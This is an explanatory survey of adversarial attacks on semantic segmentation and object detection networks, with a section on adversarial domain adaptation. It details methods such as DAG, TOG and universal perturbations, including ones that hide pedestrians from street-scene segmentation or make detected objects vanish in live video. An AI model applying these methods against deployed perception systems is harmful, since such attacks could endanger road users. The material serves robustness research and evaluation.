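# Adversarial attacks and adversarial domain adaptation in semantic segmentation and object detection

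## Pixel labelling, object detection, attacks and domain shift

Semantic segmentation and object detection are two basic tasks in computer vision. A segmentation model assigns a class label, such as "road" or "pedestrian", to every pixel of an image. An object detector draws a box around each object and names its class. Self-driving cars and robots rely on both, and segmentation is also used in medical diagnosis. Both are dense prediction tasks because the model produces many outputs for each image, whereas an image classifier produces a single label.

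Semantic segmentation and object detection models have two known weaknesses. An attacker can make changes to an image that a person wouldn't notice but that make the model's output wrong over much of the image. Accuracy also drops without an attacker when the images in use differ from the training images, such as when a model trained on clear weather is used in fog, or one trained on video game streets is used on real ones. Researchers use "adversarial" in connection with both problems, but with different meanings.

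### From image to labels and boxes

Most segmentation models and detectors begin with a backbone, a network that turns the image into a coarser grid of features (lists of numbers describing what lies around each position). Developers usually pretrain the backbone on image classification, where labelled images are plentiful, and then add layers for segmentation or detection.

*Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2016) describes the basic method for segmentation. It removes the final layer of a trained classifier and turns the remaining fully connected layers into convolutions, which apply the same filter at every position. The network produces class scores at each position of a coarse grid, and a last layer enlarges that grid to the size of the image. The grid can be 32 times smaller than the image in each direction, which blurs outlines. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*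 (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) explains that many designs therefore feed features from earlier, sharper layers into the enlarging stage.

The result is a table of K class scores for each of N pixels, and each pixel takes the class with the highest score. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) introduced the collection of street scenes used in much of this research. Its images measure 2048 × 1024 pixels and its benchmark has 19 classes, so a single image yields about 2.1 million labels chosen from about 40 million scores.

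Training minimises the cross-entropy, averaged over pixels:

$$L(x, y) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_i(y_i)$$

Here $p_i(y_i)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the true class $y_i$ at pixel $i$. The formula treats every pixel as a separate classification problem, but the scores at one pixel depend on a wide area around it, so a change in one part of the image can alter labels elsewhere.

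A detector's output has no fixed length. Gammelli and colleagues define it as a set of triples, each with a box (four numbers), a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Because the number of objects in an image isn't known in advance, most detectors generate far more candidate boxes than they need and discard nearly all of them. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) does this in two stages. First, a region proposal network places nine reference boxes of different sizes and shapes at each position of the feature grid, about 20,000 in total for an image of 1000 × 600 pixels. For each box, it outputs a score for "object or background" and four corrections to the box's position and size. The second stage takes the highest-scoring regions, assigns a class to each and corrects the boxes again. One-stage detectors such as the YOLO family skip the proposals and predict classes and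 boxes directly from the grid.

Many candidate boxes cover the same car. Non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats with the highest-scoring box that remains. In Faster R-CNN this leaves about 2,000 proposals per image. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Ultralytics YOLO26* that most convolutional detectors still depend on this step. Their own YOLO26 and the transformer-based DETR family don't need it because they learn to output one box per object.

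An attacker can also exploit non-maximum suppression, because a badly placed box with a high enough score can remove a better one that overlaps it. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also describes attacks that flood this step with invented boxes to slow the detector down.

### Measuring accuracy

Both tasks measure overlap with intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the prediction and the truth divided by the total area they cover together. If a true region has 100 pixels, the predicted region has 80, and they share 60, then the union is 100 + 80 − 60 = 120 pixels and the IoU is 60/120, or 50%. The 60 shared pixels are true positives (TP), the 20 predicted pixels outside the true region are false positives (FP), and the 40 true pixels the model missed are false negatives (FN), so the IoU is TP/(TP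 + FP + FN).

The usual metric for segmentation is mean IoU (mIoU), the IoU averaged over all classes. Cityscapes' *Benchmark Suite* pools each class's pixels over the whole test set before computing the IoU, which gives a different number from averaging the IoUs of individual images. Pooling favours large objects, as Cordts and colleagues point out. For example, a pedestrian close to the camera counts for far more than one at the end of the street.

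In object detection, a predicted box is correct if it has the right class and its IoU with a true box reaches a threshold, often 0.5. A second box on the same object is an error. Evaluation ranks all boxes of one class by confidence and computes precision and recall at each position in the list. Precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects found so far. Average precision (AP) is roughly the area under the resulting precision-recall curve, and mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over the classes.

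Many papers also average over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which rewards tight boxes. A box with an IoU of 0.72 is correct at five of the ten thresholds. Usage varies. *DINOv3 Visual Representations for Blueberry Perception Toward Robotic Harvesting* (2026) gives both figures, as "mAP50" and "mAP", while Nguyen and colleagues reserve "mAP" for the average over thresholds. The stricter average is normally much lower for the same detector, so two mAP figures are comparable only if they use the same thresholds.

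### Attacks within a pixel budget

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. Researchers usually cap the alteration to keep it hard to see. This cap, the perturbation budget ε, is the most that any pixel value may change, written as a fraction of the range from 0 to 255. With ε = 8/255, a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) treats the attack as an optimisation problem in which the model's weights θ are fixed and the goal is to find the perturbation δ that raises the loss the most while staying within the budget at every pixel.

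Gradients make the search practical. Ordinary training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. The attacker computes it with respect to the image, which shows for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it increases the loss. The fast gradient sign method takes one step of full size ε in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller ones:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

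Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $y$ is the correct answer and α is the step size. Taking only the sign of the gradient means that a pixel value moves by α whether its gradient is large or small. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ then returns any value that has strayed too far to the edge of the budget. With α = 2/255 and ε = 8/255, a value that rises at every step reaches the limit after four steps; the fifth would take it to 10 levels above the original, and the projection puts it back to 8. (The attack climbs the loss despite its name. "Descent" refers to the negative of the loss.)

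Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that other attacks using only gradients would not do much better, but their experiments were on image classifiers. The same update works for segmentation if the loss is averaged over pixels. However, Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026) stress in *TsallisPGD* that the attacker has to change thousands of predictions with one perturbation, and a defender has to protect all of them. A detector's loss has separate parts for the class, the presence of an object and the position of the box. An attacker can choose which parts to target to make the detector miss objects, report ones that aren't there or mislabel real ones.

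PGD in this form is a white-box attack because it requires the model's weights. In a transfer attack, an attacker without the weights computes the perturbation on a substitute model and applies it to the target. An adversarial patch removes the cap on how much each pixel can change but confines the change to one visible area, such as a printed sticker.

The main defence is adversarial training, which means training on attacked images. Mądry and colleagues write it as a minimisation over weights of a maximisation over perturbations:

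$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The maximization is the attack, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data, and the minimization is ordinary training on the perturbed images. In practice, the developer runs $k$ steps of PGD on each batch of images against the current weights, then updates the weights on the perturbed batch.

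In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) report results for adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. A normally trained classifier labelled 95% of clean test images correctly, but none after 20 steps of PGD. A classifier trained on 7-step PGD attacks labelled 87% of clean images correctly, and 46% under the 20-step attack.

Adversarial training also takes much more computation than normal training. Each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, about as much work as a weight update, so training with $k$ attack steps takes about $k+1$ times as much computation. Shafahi and colleagues list 5,418 minutes for the 7-step version and 780 for normal training, which is nearly seven times as long rather than the predicted eight. Their own method gets similar resistance in about the normal time by reusing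 gradients from the weight update. Wong and Rice (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, use a single attack step from a random starting point, but warn that one-step training can suddenly fail, which they call "catastrophic overfitting". These savings matter more for dense prediction because a Cityscapes image has 2,048 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image.

### Domain shift and the usual test pairs

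Domain shift, a difference between a model's training images and the images it is used on, can be mundane. Cordts and colleagues tested a segmentation network on the Cityscapes images taken at low temperatures, and it scored 4.5 points higher than on the whole test set, which they attributed to the softer light of cloudy days. They deliberately recorded nothing in heavy rain or snow, so the dataset doesn't include these larger shifts.

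The obvious remedy is to label images from the new setting. For Cityscapes that took more than an hour and a half per image on average, or upwards of 7,500 hours for the 5,000 images with fine labels. Unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA) is an attempt to avoid this work. The developer has labelled images from a source domain and unlabelled images from a target domain, and wants a model that is accurate on the target. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Robustness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Semantic Segmentation*, write the typical loss as

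$$L_{seg}(X_s, Y_s) + \alpha L_{dis}(X_s, X_t)$$

where $L_{seg}$ is the ordinary segmentation loss on source images $X_s$ with labels $Y_s$. The term $L_{dis}$ measures how far apart the source images and the target images $X_t$ are, usually after the network has processed them, and it needs no target labels. The factor α (unrelated to the step size in PGD) sets its weight. Many methods add self-training, in which the model's own confident predictions on target images, known as pseudo-labels, serve as labels for further training. Some of them are wrong, and the model then learns the mistakes.

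Computer graphics supply cheap source images, because the rendering software does much of the labelling. Four pairs of datasets recur throughout the literature:

| Source, with labels | Target, without labels | Task | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA5: 24,966 images from the video game Grand Theft Auto V | Cityscapes | Segmentation | Rendered to real |
| SYNTHIA: 9,400 images of a virtual city | Cityscapes | Segmentation | Rendered to real |
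| SIM10k: 10,000 images from the same game, with boxes around cars | Cityscapes | Detection of cars | Rendered to real |
| Cityscapes | Foggy Cityscapes | Detection | Clear to foggy |

When Cityscapes is the target domain, researchers normally train on its 2,975 training images without their labels and report accuracy on the 500 validation images. The labels of the 1,525 test images are not public. Foggy Cityscapes adds synthetic fog to the original photographs. The scenes and bounding boxes stay the same, which isolates the effect of the fog, but the results may not carry over to real fog. Cityscapes' *dataset overview* lists fog and rain versions among the extensions by other researchers.

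### Two meanings of "adversarial"

In attack research the adversary is someone who alters the input to cause an error, whereas in domain adaptation it is a second network, the domain discriminator. The discriminator learns to classify the main network's features or outputs as source or target, while the main network is trained to make that classification fail. If the discriminator ends up doing no better than chance, it can no longer tell the two domains apart. After training, the developer discards the discriminator and keeps the main network. This method is called adversarial alignment, and $L_{dis}$ in the loss above is most often a discriminator's loss.

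Adversarial training and adversarial alignment are both called adversarial because each sets a minimisation against a maximisation. In adversarial training, the maximisation searches for the worst small change to each image, while in adversarial alignment it searches for the discriminator that best separates two collections of images.

Adapting a model to a new domain does not necessarily make it robust to attacks. Yang and colleagues took BDL, a segmentation model adapted from GTA5 to Cityscapes, and tested it on images with perturbations computed on a different network. At the largest of their three perturbation budgets, its mIoU fell from 48.5% to 6.5%. There is also no reason to assume that adversarial training prepares a model for a new domain, since it covers only images within ε of the training images. Thick fog can change a pixel value by far more than 8 levels out of 255, and a real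 street differs from a rendered one almost everywhere, so both lie well outside the budget.

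## Dense Adversary Generation, the 2017 attack on both segmentation and detection

Early research on adversarial examples dealt with image classifiers. In 2017 Xie, Wang and colleagues extended the idea to dense prediction in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*. They observed that both tasks are based on classifying many items in one image, which they call targets. The targets are pixels in segmentation and proposed boxes in detection. Their algorithm, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), works on both kinds of target.

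### How the algorithm works

DAG starts from an image $X$ with targets $t_1, \dots, t_N$, where target $t_n$ has the correct class $l_n$. It gives each target a wrong class $l'_n$ to aim for. To choose these, it randomly reassigns the list of classes for each image so that no class maps to itself. All the dog pixels in an image might aim for "train", for example. The loss is a sum over all targets:

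$$L = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left[ f_{l_n}(X, t_n) - f_{l'_n}(X, t_n) \right]$$

Here $f_c(X, t_n)$ is the network's score for class $c$ at target $t_n$, before the scores become probabilities. The attack lowers this loss, which pushes the correct class down and the chosen wrong class up. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Run the network on the current image $X_m$ and find the targets it still classifies correctly. These form the active set $T_m$.
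2. For each active target, subtract the gradient of the correct class's score from the gradient of the wrong class's score. Add up the results to get $r_m$.
3. Rescale $r_m$ so that its largest entry is 0.5, which is half a level on the scale from 0 to 255: $r'_m = 0.5\, r_m / \|r_m\|_\infty$.
4. Add $r'_m$ to the image.

The attack stops when the active set is empty, or after 200 iterations for segmentation and 150 for detection. Fewer than 1% of images reached the limit with targets still active.

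The active set limits the attack to targets that are still classified correctly. A misclassified target rejoins the set if a later step makes it correct again. Later segmentation attacks give pixels graded weights instead of either including or excluding them.

DAG's step also differs from PGD's, which changes almost every pixel value by the same amount. DAG changes each value in proportion to its gradient, so most values move by much less than half a level out of 255. DAG has no perturbation budget. The changes stay small mainly because the attack stops early. On average, it needed 32 iterations for a segmentation network with an AlexNet backbone and 54 for one with the larger VGG backbone. The typical change to a pixel was less than one level.

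### The proposal problem

For segmentation, the attacker can treat every pixel as a target. Choosing targets is harder for detection. Two opposite corners define a box, so an image with K pixels has on the order of K² possible boxes, far too many to attack one by one.

Faster R-CNN classifies only the boxes that its first stage proposes. Attacking only the boxes proposed for the original image can fail, because the perturbed image leads the first stage to propose a different set. The second stage may still classify these new boxes correctly, since the attack did not cover them.

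Xie and colleagues solved this by attacking many more boxes. While computing the perturbation, they raised the IoU threshold for non-maximum suppression in the first stage from 0.70 to 0.90, so that it removed only near-duplicates. This increased the average number of proposals from about 300 to about 3,000. Most boxes that the detector might later propose are then within a few pixels of an attacked box, and the attack usually causes errors on them too. From the larger set, they kept only proposals that overlapped a true object with an IoU above 0.1 and that the detector scored above 0.1 for that object's class. The attack grew stronger as they raised the suppression threshold.

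"Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection" concludes that detectors are harder to attack than segmentation networks because there are so many possible boxes. The iteration counts only partly support this. With a VGG backbone, the attack took an average of 41 iterations on the detector and 54 on the segmentation network. With the smaller backbones, it took 47 on the detector and 32 on the segmentation network. After filtering, the attack also had only hundreds of active boxes to deal with, compared with tens of thousands of active pixels. The main difficulty seems to be that the boxes change when the image does.

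### Results on undefended models

The tests used PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs with 20 object classes plus background. The last column gives the accuracy after randomly shuffling the rows and columns of the perturbation.

| Model | Metric | Clean | Attacked | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN, AlexNet backbone | mIoU | 48.04 | 3.98 | 48.04 |
| FCN, VGG backbone | mIoU | 65.49 | 4.09 | 65.47 |
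| Faster R-CNN, VGG, trained on VOC 2007 | mAP | 69.14 | 5.92 | 68.68 |
| Faster R-CNN, VGG, trained on VOC 2007 and 2012 | mAP | 72.07 | 3.36 | 71.97 |

Shuffling the perturbation keeps all its values but destroys its spatial pattern, and the attack then has almost no effect. The damage therefore comes from the pattern rather than the amount of noise. Training on more data, from both years, made the detector more accurate on clean images but less accurate under attack.

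The remaining 4% mIoU probably overstates how much the segmentation networks still got right. DAG did not attack targets labelled "background", which is one of the 21 classes. An IoU of 85% on that class and zero on all the others would give an mIoU of about 4%.

None of these models had any defence. DAG is much weaker against segmentation models trained with DDC-AT, a form of adversarial training covered later.

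### Making objects vanish, appear or change class

DAG needs a region proposal network, so it can't attack one-stage detectors such as YOLO. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, avoided this restriction by using the detector's ordinary training loss. TOG runs PGD on the image with a false "correct answer", which determines the kind of error:

- To make objects vanish, the attacker sets the correct answer to "no objects" and lowers the loss.
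- To invent objects, the attacker takes the detector's own output on the clean image as the correct answer and raises the loss.
- To mislabel objects, the attacker keeps the boxes, replaces each class with a wrong one and lowers the loss.

With ε of about 8/255 and ten steps, the vanishing attack cut the mAP of a YOLOv3 detector on PASCAL VOC from 83.43% to 0.31%, and the fabrication attack cut it to 1.41%. Mislabelling cut it to 1.73% when the attacker chose the least likely class for each object, and to 4.58% with the most likely wrong class. These scores are all close to zero, but the vanishing attack leaves no detections, while the fabrication attack produces detections all over the image.

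*Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a second paper from the same group, compared TOG with DAG on Faster R-CNN. TOG lowered mAP from 67.37% to 2.64% in 1.7 seconds per image, while DAG lowered it to 3.56% in 8 seconds. DAG was slower but made a subtler change, with a perturbation more than twenty times smaller by Euclidean distance.

Nguyen and colleagues ran five open-source attacks under equal conditions, with ten queries to the detector per image and a perturbation budget of 10/255 for the attacks that use one. TOG was the strongest when the attacker had the model's weights, and cut Faster R-CNN's score on COCO, a dataset with 80 object classes, from 58.1% to 25.8%. Nguyen and colleagues had to rewrite TOG for their software, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the size of the drop. Their version reduced YOLOv3's score on COCO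 from 52.8% to 21.7%, while Chow and colleagues had reduced a YOLOv3 model of similar accuracy to 3.5% there with a smaller budget and the same number of steps.

The attack reduced detection scores most on small objects. Perturbations that Nguyen and colleagues computed on two other detectors lowered the score of a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-101 backbone by 27% on objects smaller than 32 × 32 pixels and by 13.5% on objects larger than 96 × 96.

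They also found that newer detectors were more resistant to transferred attacks. With perturbations from four detectors, the same Faster R-CNN lost 23% of its score, while the largest version of Grounding DINO, a recent detector pretrained on images and text, lost 6%. Random noise of the same maximum size lowered their scores by 5% and 2.5%. DETR, a transformer-based detector, was an exception. It looked unusually robust when the attacker had its weights, losing only 8%, but it lost 25% under the transferred attack.

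More recent work suggests that the attack was a poor fit for DETR. Such detectors have no region proposals or non-maximum suppression to exploit. Their encoder recomputes the features at each position as a weighted mix of features from other positions, using weights called attention scores. In *Corrupting Attention*, Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) attack these scores directly. They record the scores on the clean image at positions inside detected boxes and define a corrupted version, such as equal weight everywhere. PGD then changes the image until the scores approach that version, without using the detector's output.

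With ε = 8/255 and ten steps, this attack reduced DETR's mAP, averaged over the stricter IoU thresholds, from 42.1 to 0.97. It reduced the mAP of DINO-Swin-L, a later and more accurate detector of the same family, from 56.8 to 1.44, while the strongest earlier attack reduced it to 7.3. Three other ways of corrupting the attention also brought DETR below 3 mAP. The newer design therefore offers little protection against an attacker who has the weights and uses a suitable attack.

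### Transfer between networks and tasks

Xie and colleagues also used DAG's perturbations for transfer attacks on models with different training data, architectures and tasks:

| Perturbation computed on | Tested on | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ZFNet, VOC 2007 | The same design, trained on VOC 2007 and 2012 | 61.07 mAP | 22.15 mAP |
| Faster R-CNN, ZFNet, VOC 2007 | Faster R-CNN, VGG, VOC 2007 | 69.14 mAP | 66.01 mAP |
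| FCN, VGG | DeepLab, VGG | 70.72 mIoU | 45.16 mIoU |
| FCN, VGG | DeepLab, ResNet-101 | 76.11 mIoU | 73.98 mIoU |
| Faster R-CNN, VGG | FCN, VGG | 54.87 mIoU | 43.06 mIoU |
| FCN, VGG | Faster R-CNN, VGG | 68.88 mAP | 56.33 mAP |

Perturbations generated for one model transferred to another with the same backbone, even if one was a detector and the other a segmentation network. They had little effect on models with a different backbone, even within the same task. Overlapping training images don't explain this pattern, since perturbations generated for one ZFNet detector lowered another's mAP from 56.03% to 25.40% even though the two had no training images in common.

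Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, found much the same with newer models. They attacked object detectors and instance segmentation models, which outline each object separately, on images of road traffic. They limited perturbations to 16/255 and used 40 steps of PGD. A perturbation computed on Faster R-CNN reduced Mask R-CNN, an instance segmentation model with the same ResNet-50 backbone, from 19.8 to 1.5 mAP. One computed on Mask R-CNN reduced Faster R-CNN from 30.2 to 8.8 mAP.

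Their results also separate the effect of the backbone from that of the rest of the detector. The same Faster R-CNN fell to 0.34 mAP under a perturbation from RetinaNet, a one-stage detector with the same backbone, but only to 18.4 mAP under one from another Faster R-CNN with a transformer backbone.

Other experiments show that a shared backbone isn't always enough for an attack to transfer. Chow and colleagues transferred TOG from Faster R-CNN to SSD300, a one-stage detector that also has a VGG backbone, and mAP fell only from 76.11% to 75.80%. Image size may be part of the reason. Faster R-CNN used 600 × 600 pixel images and SSD300 used 300 × 300, and shrinking an image can erase fine detail in the perturbation. Even the original Faster R-CNN recovered to 50.15% mAP when they shrank its attacked images to 300 × 300. But the attack also failed on SSD512, where the images shrink much less.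 Nguyen and colleagues also got inconsistent results with matching backbones, though their attack was weak even on the model it was computed on. Chen and colleagues' larger budget may explain some of the disagreement.

Transfer can also be poor in more specialised tasks. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) covers models that compare two aerial or satellite images and label what has changed. Attacks succeeded 88.11% of the time on the model used to compute them and 4.43% on others. The highest rate between two different models was 26.59%, for a pair that shared an encoder.

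Combining several substitutes can improve transfer. Xie and colleagues summed perturbations from two detectors and two segmentation networks and tested the result on R-FCN, a detector with an unrelated ResNet-101 backbone. The summed perturbation reduced its mAP from 80.20% to 64.52%, while the best single perturbation reduced it to 73.86%. This test used only 110 images. Nguyen and colleagues also found that four varied substitutes worked better than two.

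### One perturbation for every image

The attacks above compute a new perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that an attacker can add to any image. Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017) showed in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* that such patterns exist for segmentation. This wasn't obvious, because neighbouring labels depend on overlapping areas of the image, so an attacker can't choose the changes for each label separately.

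Their method averages the gradient over a set of training images, takes a small step based on the sign of that average, and clips the pattern to the budget, usually 10/255. They computed the pattern for an FCN on Cityscapes and tried two goals.

In the first, the attacker tried to make the network output the labels of one fixed street scene for every image. On new images, 91.0% of pixels received the attacker's target label, or 60.9% when the perturbation was limited to 2/255. Some of these pixels would probably have matched anyway, because most Cityscapes images have road at the bottom and buildings at the sides.

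The second goal was to hide pedestrians and leave everything else unchanged. The attack tried to give each pedestrian pixel the label of the nearest non-pedestrian pixel. Because pedestrians cover so little of an image, the attack with the ordinary loss mostly preserved the background and hid only 41% of pedestrian pixels. With nearly all the weight on pedestrian pixels, it hid 92% of them and kept 86% of the background labels.

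Metzen and colleagues also addressed competition between pixels, where a change that moves one pixel towards its target label moves another away from its own. They set the loss to zero for any pixel that already had its target label with a confidence above 75%. This serves the same purpose as DAG's active set, but with a safety margin.

The fixed-scene pattern also cut the IoU of PSPNet, a different segmentation network, from 75.8% to 8.8%. However, PSPNet's output did not match the scene the attacker wanted, as the IoU between the two was only 9.5%. DAG had much less effect across architectures, perhaps because it stops as soon as every target is misclassified, which leaves a perturbation too small to fool another network.

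Universal perturbations work on detectors too, though less well than perturbations made for each image. Chow and colleagues lowered YOLOv3 from 83.43% to 14.16% mAP with one pattern, and SSD512 from 79.83% to 46.17%. For a smaller YOLOv3 model, the pattern took eight hours to compute but about a thousandth of a second to apply. That speed makes the attack practical against live video if the attacker can alter the digital image before it reaches the detector.

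### SegTrans and the role of context

*SegTrans* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why attacks on segmentation models transfer poorly. First, a model can use context to recognise a damaged object, such as a motorcycle with a rider on top of it. Second, a perturbation tends to exploit features specific to the substitute model, while other networks rely on different parts of the image.

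SegTrans tries to avoid both problems by hiding most of the image while it computes the perturbation. It divides the image into 16 cells, keeps a small random region in each and blacks out the rest. Each iteration combines the gradients from five such masked copies. The perturbation therefore has to work on isolated fragments of the scene.

The tests used a budget of 8/255 and measured success by how many points mIoU fell. One test targeted DeepLabV3+ with a ResNet-101 backbone, which scored 75.62% on clean PASCAL VOC images. Perturbations from an FCN with a ResNet-50 backbone lowered that score by 62.60 points. PGD lowered it by 37.93 points, and EBAD, an attack designed to combine several substitutes, lowered it by 49.91.

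Part of this advantage may come from a larger perturbation. All the methods had the same cap per pixel, but SegTrans's mean squared change was about five times that of PGD. MI-FGSM, an older attack that adds momentum to the gradient steps, is a fairer comparison because it distorts the image almost as much as SegTrans. It lowered the score by 51.10 points in the same test. On Cityscapes, with DeepLabV1 as the substitute, the gap was only 54.10 to 50.82.

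Song and colleagues' results vary widely with the substitute's backbone, although they write that the choice of substitute has little effect. When the substitute, an FCN, had the same ResNet-101 backbone as the target, SegTrans lowered the target's mIoU by 73.56 points, almost to zero. With a MobileNet backbone, the drop was 35.03 points.

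## The Segmentation Ensemble Attack and why pixels must be weighted

Researchers at first thought that segmentation models resisted attack better than image classifiers because the attacker has to change so many labels at once. Later work found that much of this apparent resistance came from weak attacks, which drew most of their gradient from pixels that were already misclassified. Attacks that weight the pixels differently do far more damage within the same perturbation budget. The Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) combines three of these attacks to test robustness.

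### The early view

Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017), in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, tested eight architectures on PASCAL VOC and Cityscapes. They used single-step and multi-step attacks (ten steps at 8/255), with perturbation budgets from 0.25/255 to 32/255. They reported each model's IoU under attack as a percentage of its IoU on clean images.

Models with a ResNet backbone kept more of their accuracy under attack than those with the older VGG backbone. Model size mattered less, since E-Net (1.5 MB) was about as robust as Dilated-Net, which is 341 times larger. The most robust model was a version of DeepLab v2 that processes the image at three sizes, although PSPNet was more accurate on clean images. Every model lost at least 9% of its IoU even under the smallest perturbations, which usually disappear when pixel values are rounded to whole numbers.

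The study compared segmentation models with one another and recommended DeepLab v2 for safety-critical uses because of its "inherent robustness". Later papers cited the study for the broader claim that segmentation is inherently more robust than classification.

But some of the study's own experiments showed how easily a weak attack can make a model look strong. Adding a conditional random field (CRF), an extra stage that encourages similar neighbouring pixels to take the same label, made a network noticeably more resistant to ordinary attacks. Arnab and colleagues found that this was because the CRF raised the network's average confidence from 95.2% to 99.1%, not because it smoothed the labels. The higher confidence left the attacker with a loss close to zero and hardly any gradient to follow, an effect known as gradient masking. Perturbations computed without the CRF worked better against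 the full network than those computed with it. The CRF's advantage also nearly vanished when the attack aimed for the least likely class, which gives a large loss and a useful gradient.

Preprocessing the image gave similar results. An attack with a budget of 8/255 reduced DeepLab v2's IoU to 15.5%. Compressing the attacked image as a JPEG raised the IoU to 47.7%. But when the attacker averaged the gradient over random JPEG compressions while computing the perturbation, the IoU fell to 19.7%.

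### The argument from many outputs

Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, gave the early view a theoretical basis. They treat each output, such as the label of one pixel, as a separate task. The attacker raises the average loss over $M$ tasks, so the gradient available to the attack is the average of the tasks' gradients $r_1, \dots, r_M$:

$$R = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{c=1}^{M} r_c$$

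For a very small perturbation, the length of $R$ determines how much the attacker can raise the average loss. If the gradients are independent, have mean zero and have the same expected squared length $\sigma^2$, they partly cancel, and the expected squared length of $R$ is $\sigma^2/M$. Vulnerability therefore falls as $1/\sqrt{M}$, so a model with 100 independent outputs would be a tenth as vulnerable as a model with one.

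Neighbouring pixels aren't independent, however, and Mao and colleagues also derive a formula for correlated tasks. If every pair of gradients has the same correlation ρ, it reduces to

$$\text{vulnerability} \propto \sqrt{\frac{1 + (M-1)\rho}{M}}$$

As $M$ grows, this approaches $\sqrt{\rho}$ instead of zero. With a correlation of 0.1, a model with a million output pixels would still be about 32% as vulnerable as a model with a single output.

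To test the idea, they took a network trained on Cityscapes and attacked random subsets of its output pixels. As the subset grew, the gradient became shorter and accuracy under attack rose. The gains were fastest for small subsets, whose pixels tend to lie far apart and so have less correlated gradients. They also trained 110 models on pairs of tasks, such as segmentation and depth estimation. In 90 of them, the main task was more robust to attack than in a model trained on that task alone.

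Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, disputed the claim about extra tasks. They found that adding tasks blindly or adjusting their weights gives "a false sense of robustness", and that the benefit depends on which tasks the developer combines. Their criticism is about added tasks, not the number of pixels, so it doesn't settle the argument about segmentation.

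That argument also has a weakness, because it describes how the average loss responds to a very small perturbation, while an attacker wants to change as many labels as possible. A larger increase in average loss does not always change more labels. Mao and colleagues' results show how much a network's score can depend on the attack. Their segmentation network trained on a single task scored 48.58% mIoU on clean Cityscapes images, 10.15% after 100 steps of PGD with a budget of 4/255, and 5.04% under Houdini, an attack that targets mIoU more directly.

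### Why cross-entropy makes a weak attack

When PGD attacks an image classifier, it can raise the loss only by making a single prediction worse. Once the label is wrong, the attack has succeeded, and raising the loss further does it no harm. In segmentation, the loss is averaged over pixels, so PGD can keep raising it by making misclassified pixels more wrong while the correct ones stay correct.

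The cross-entropy loss at a pixel is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the true class. In a model with two classes, a pixel with $p = 0.01$ is already misclassified, so lowering $p$ to 0.001 adds 2.30 to the total loss without changing the label. Lowering $p$ from 0.9 to 0.49 at a correctly classified pixel makes it wrong but adds only 0.61.

The gradient has the same bias. The network computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits to probabilities. In a two-class model, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to a pixel's logits has length

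$$\|\nabla_u L_{CE}\| = \sqrt{2}\,(1-p)$$

This length is 1.40 for the wrong pixel and 0.14 for the right one, so the pixel that no longer matters has ten times the influence. The gradient with respect to the image also depends on how the network computes the logits, but these lengths determine how much each pixel counts. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) shows that the bias also holds with more classes. For $K$ classes, the squared length lies between $\frac{K}{K-1}(1-p)^2$ and $(1-p)^2 + (1-p)$, and both bounds rise as $p$ falls.

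PGD can still reach the remaining pixels if it runs for long enough. *SegPGD* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) attacked an adversarially trained PSPNet on Cityscapes, and the model's mIoU fell from 28.79% after 10 iterations to 17.3% after 20, 9.29% after 40 and 3.95% after 100. Stopping at 10 iterations would have made the model look fairly robust.

### Changing the weight of each pixel

The simplest remedy is to leave out pixels that are already misclassified, as Dense Adversary Generation does with its active set. Masked cross-entropy applies the same rule to the cross-entropy loss. But the loss then does nothing to keep those pixels misclassified. A step that changes the labels of other pixels can return them to their correct labels, and the attack may alternate between the two groups.

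SegPGD, the attack that Gu and colleagues introduced, deals with this by bringing the wrong pixels back gradually. It splits the pixels into those that are correct, $P^T$, and those that are wrong, $P^F$, and weights their losses differently:

$$L = \frac{1-\lambda}{N}\sum_{j \in P^T} L_j + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{k \in P^F} L_k, \qquad \lambda(t) = \frac{t-1}{2T}$$

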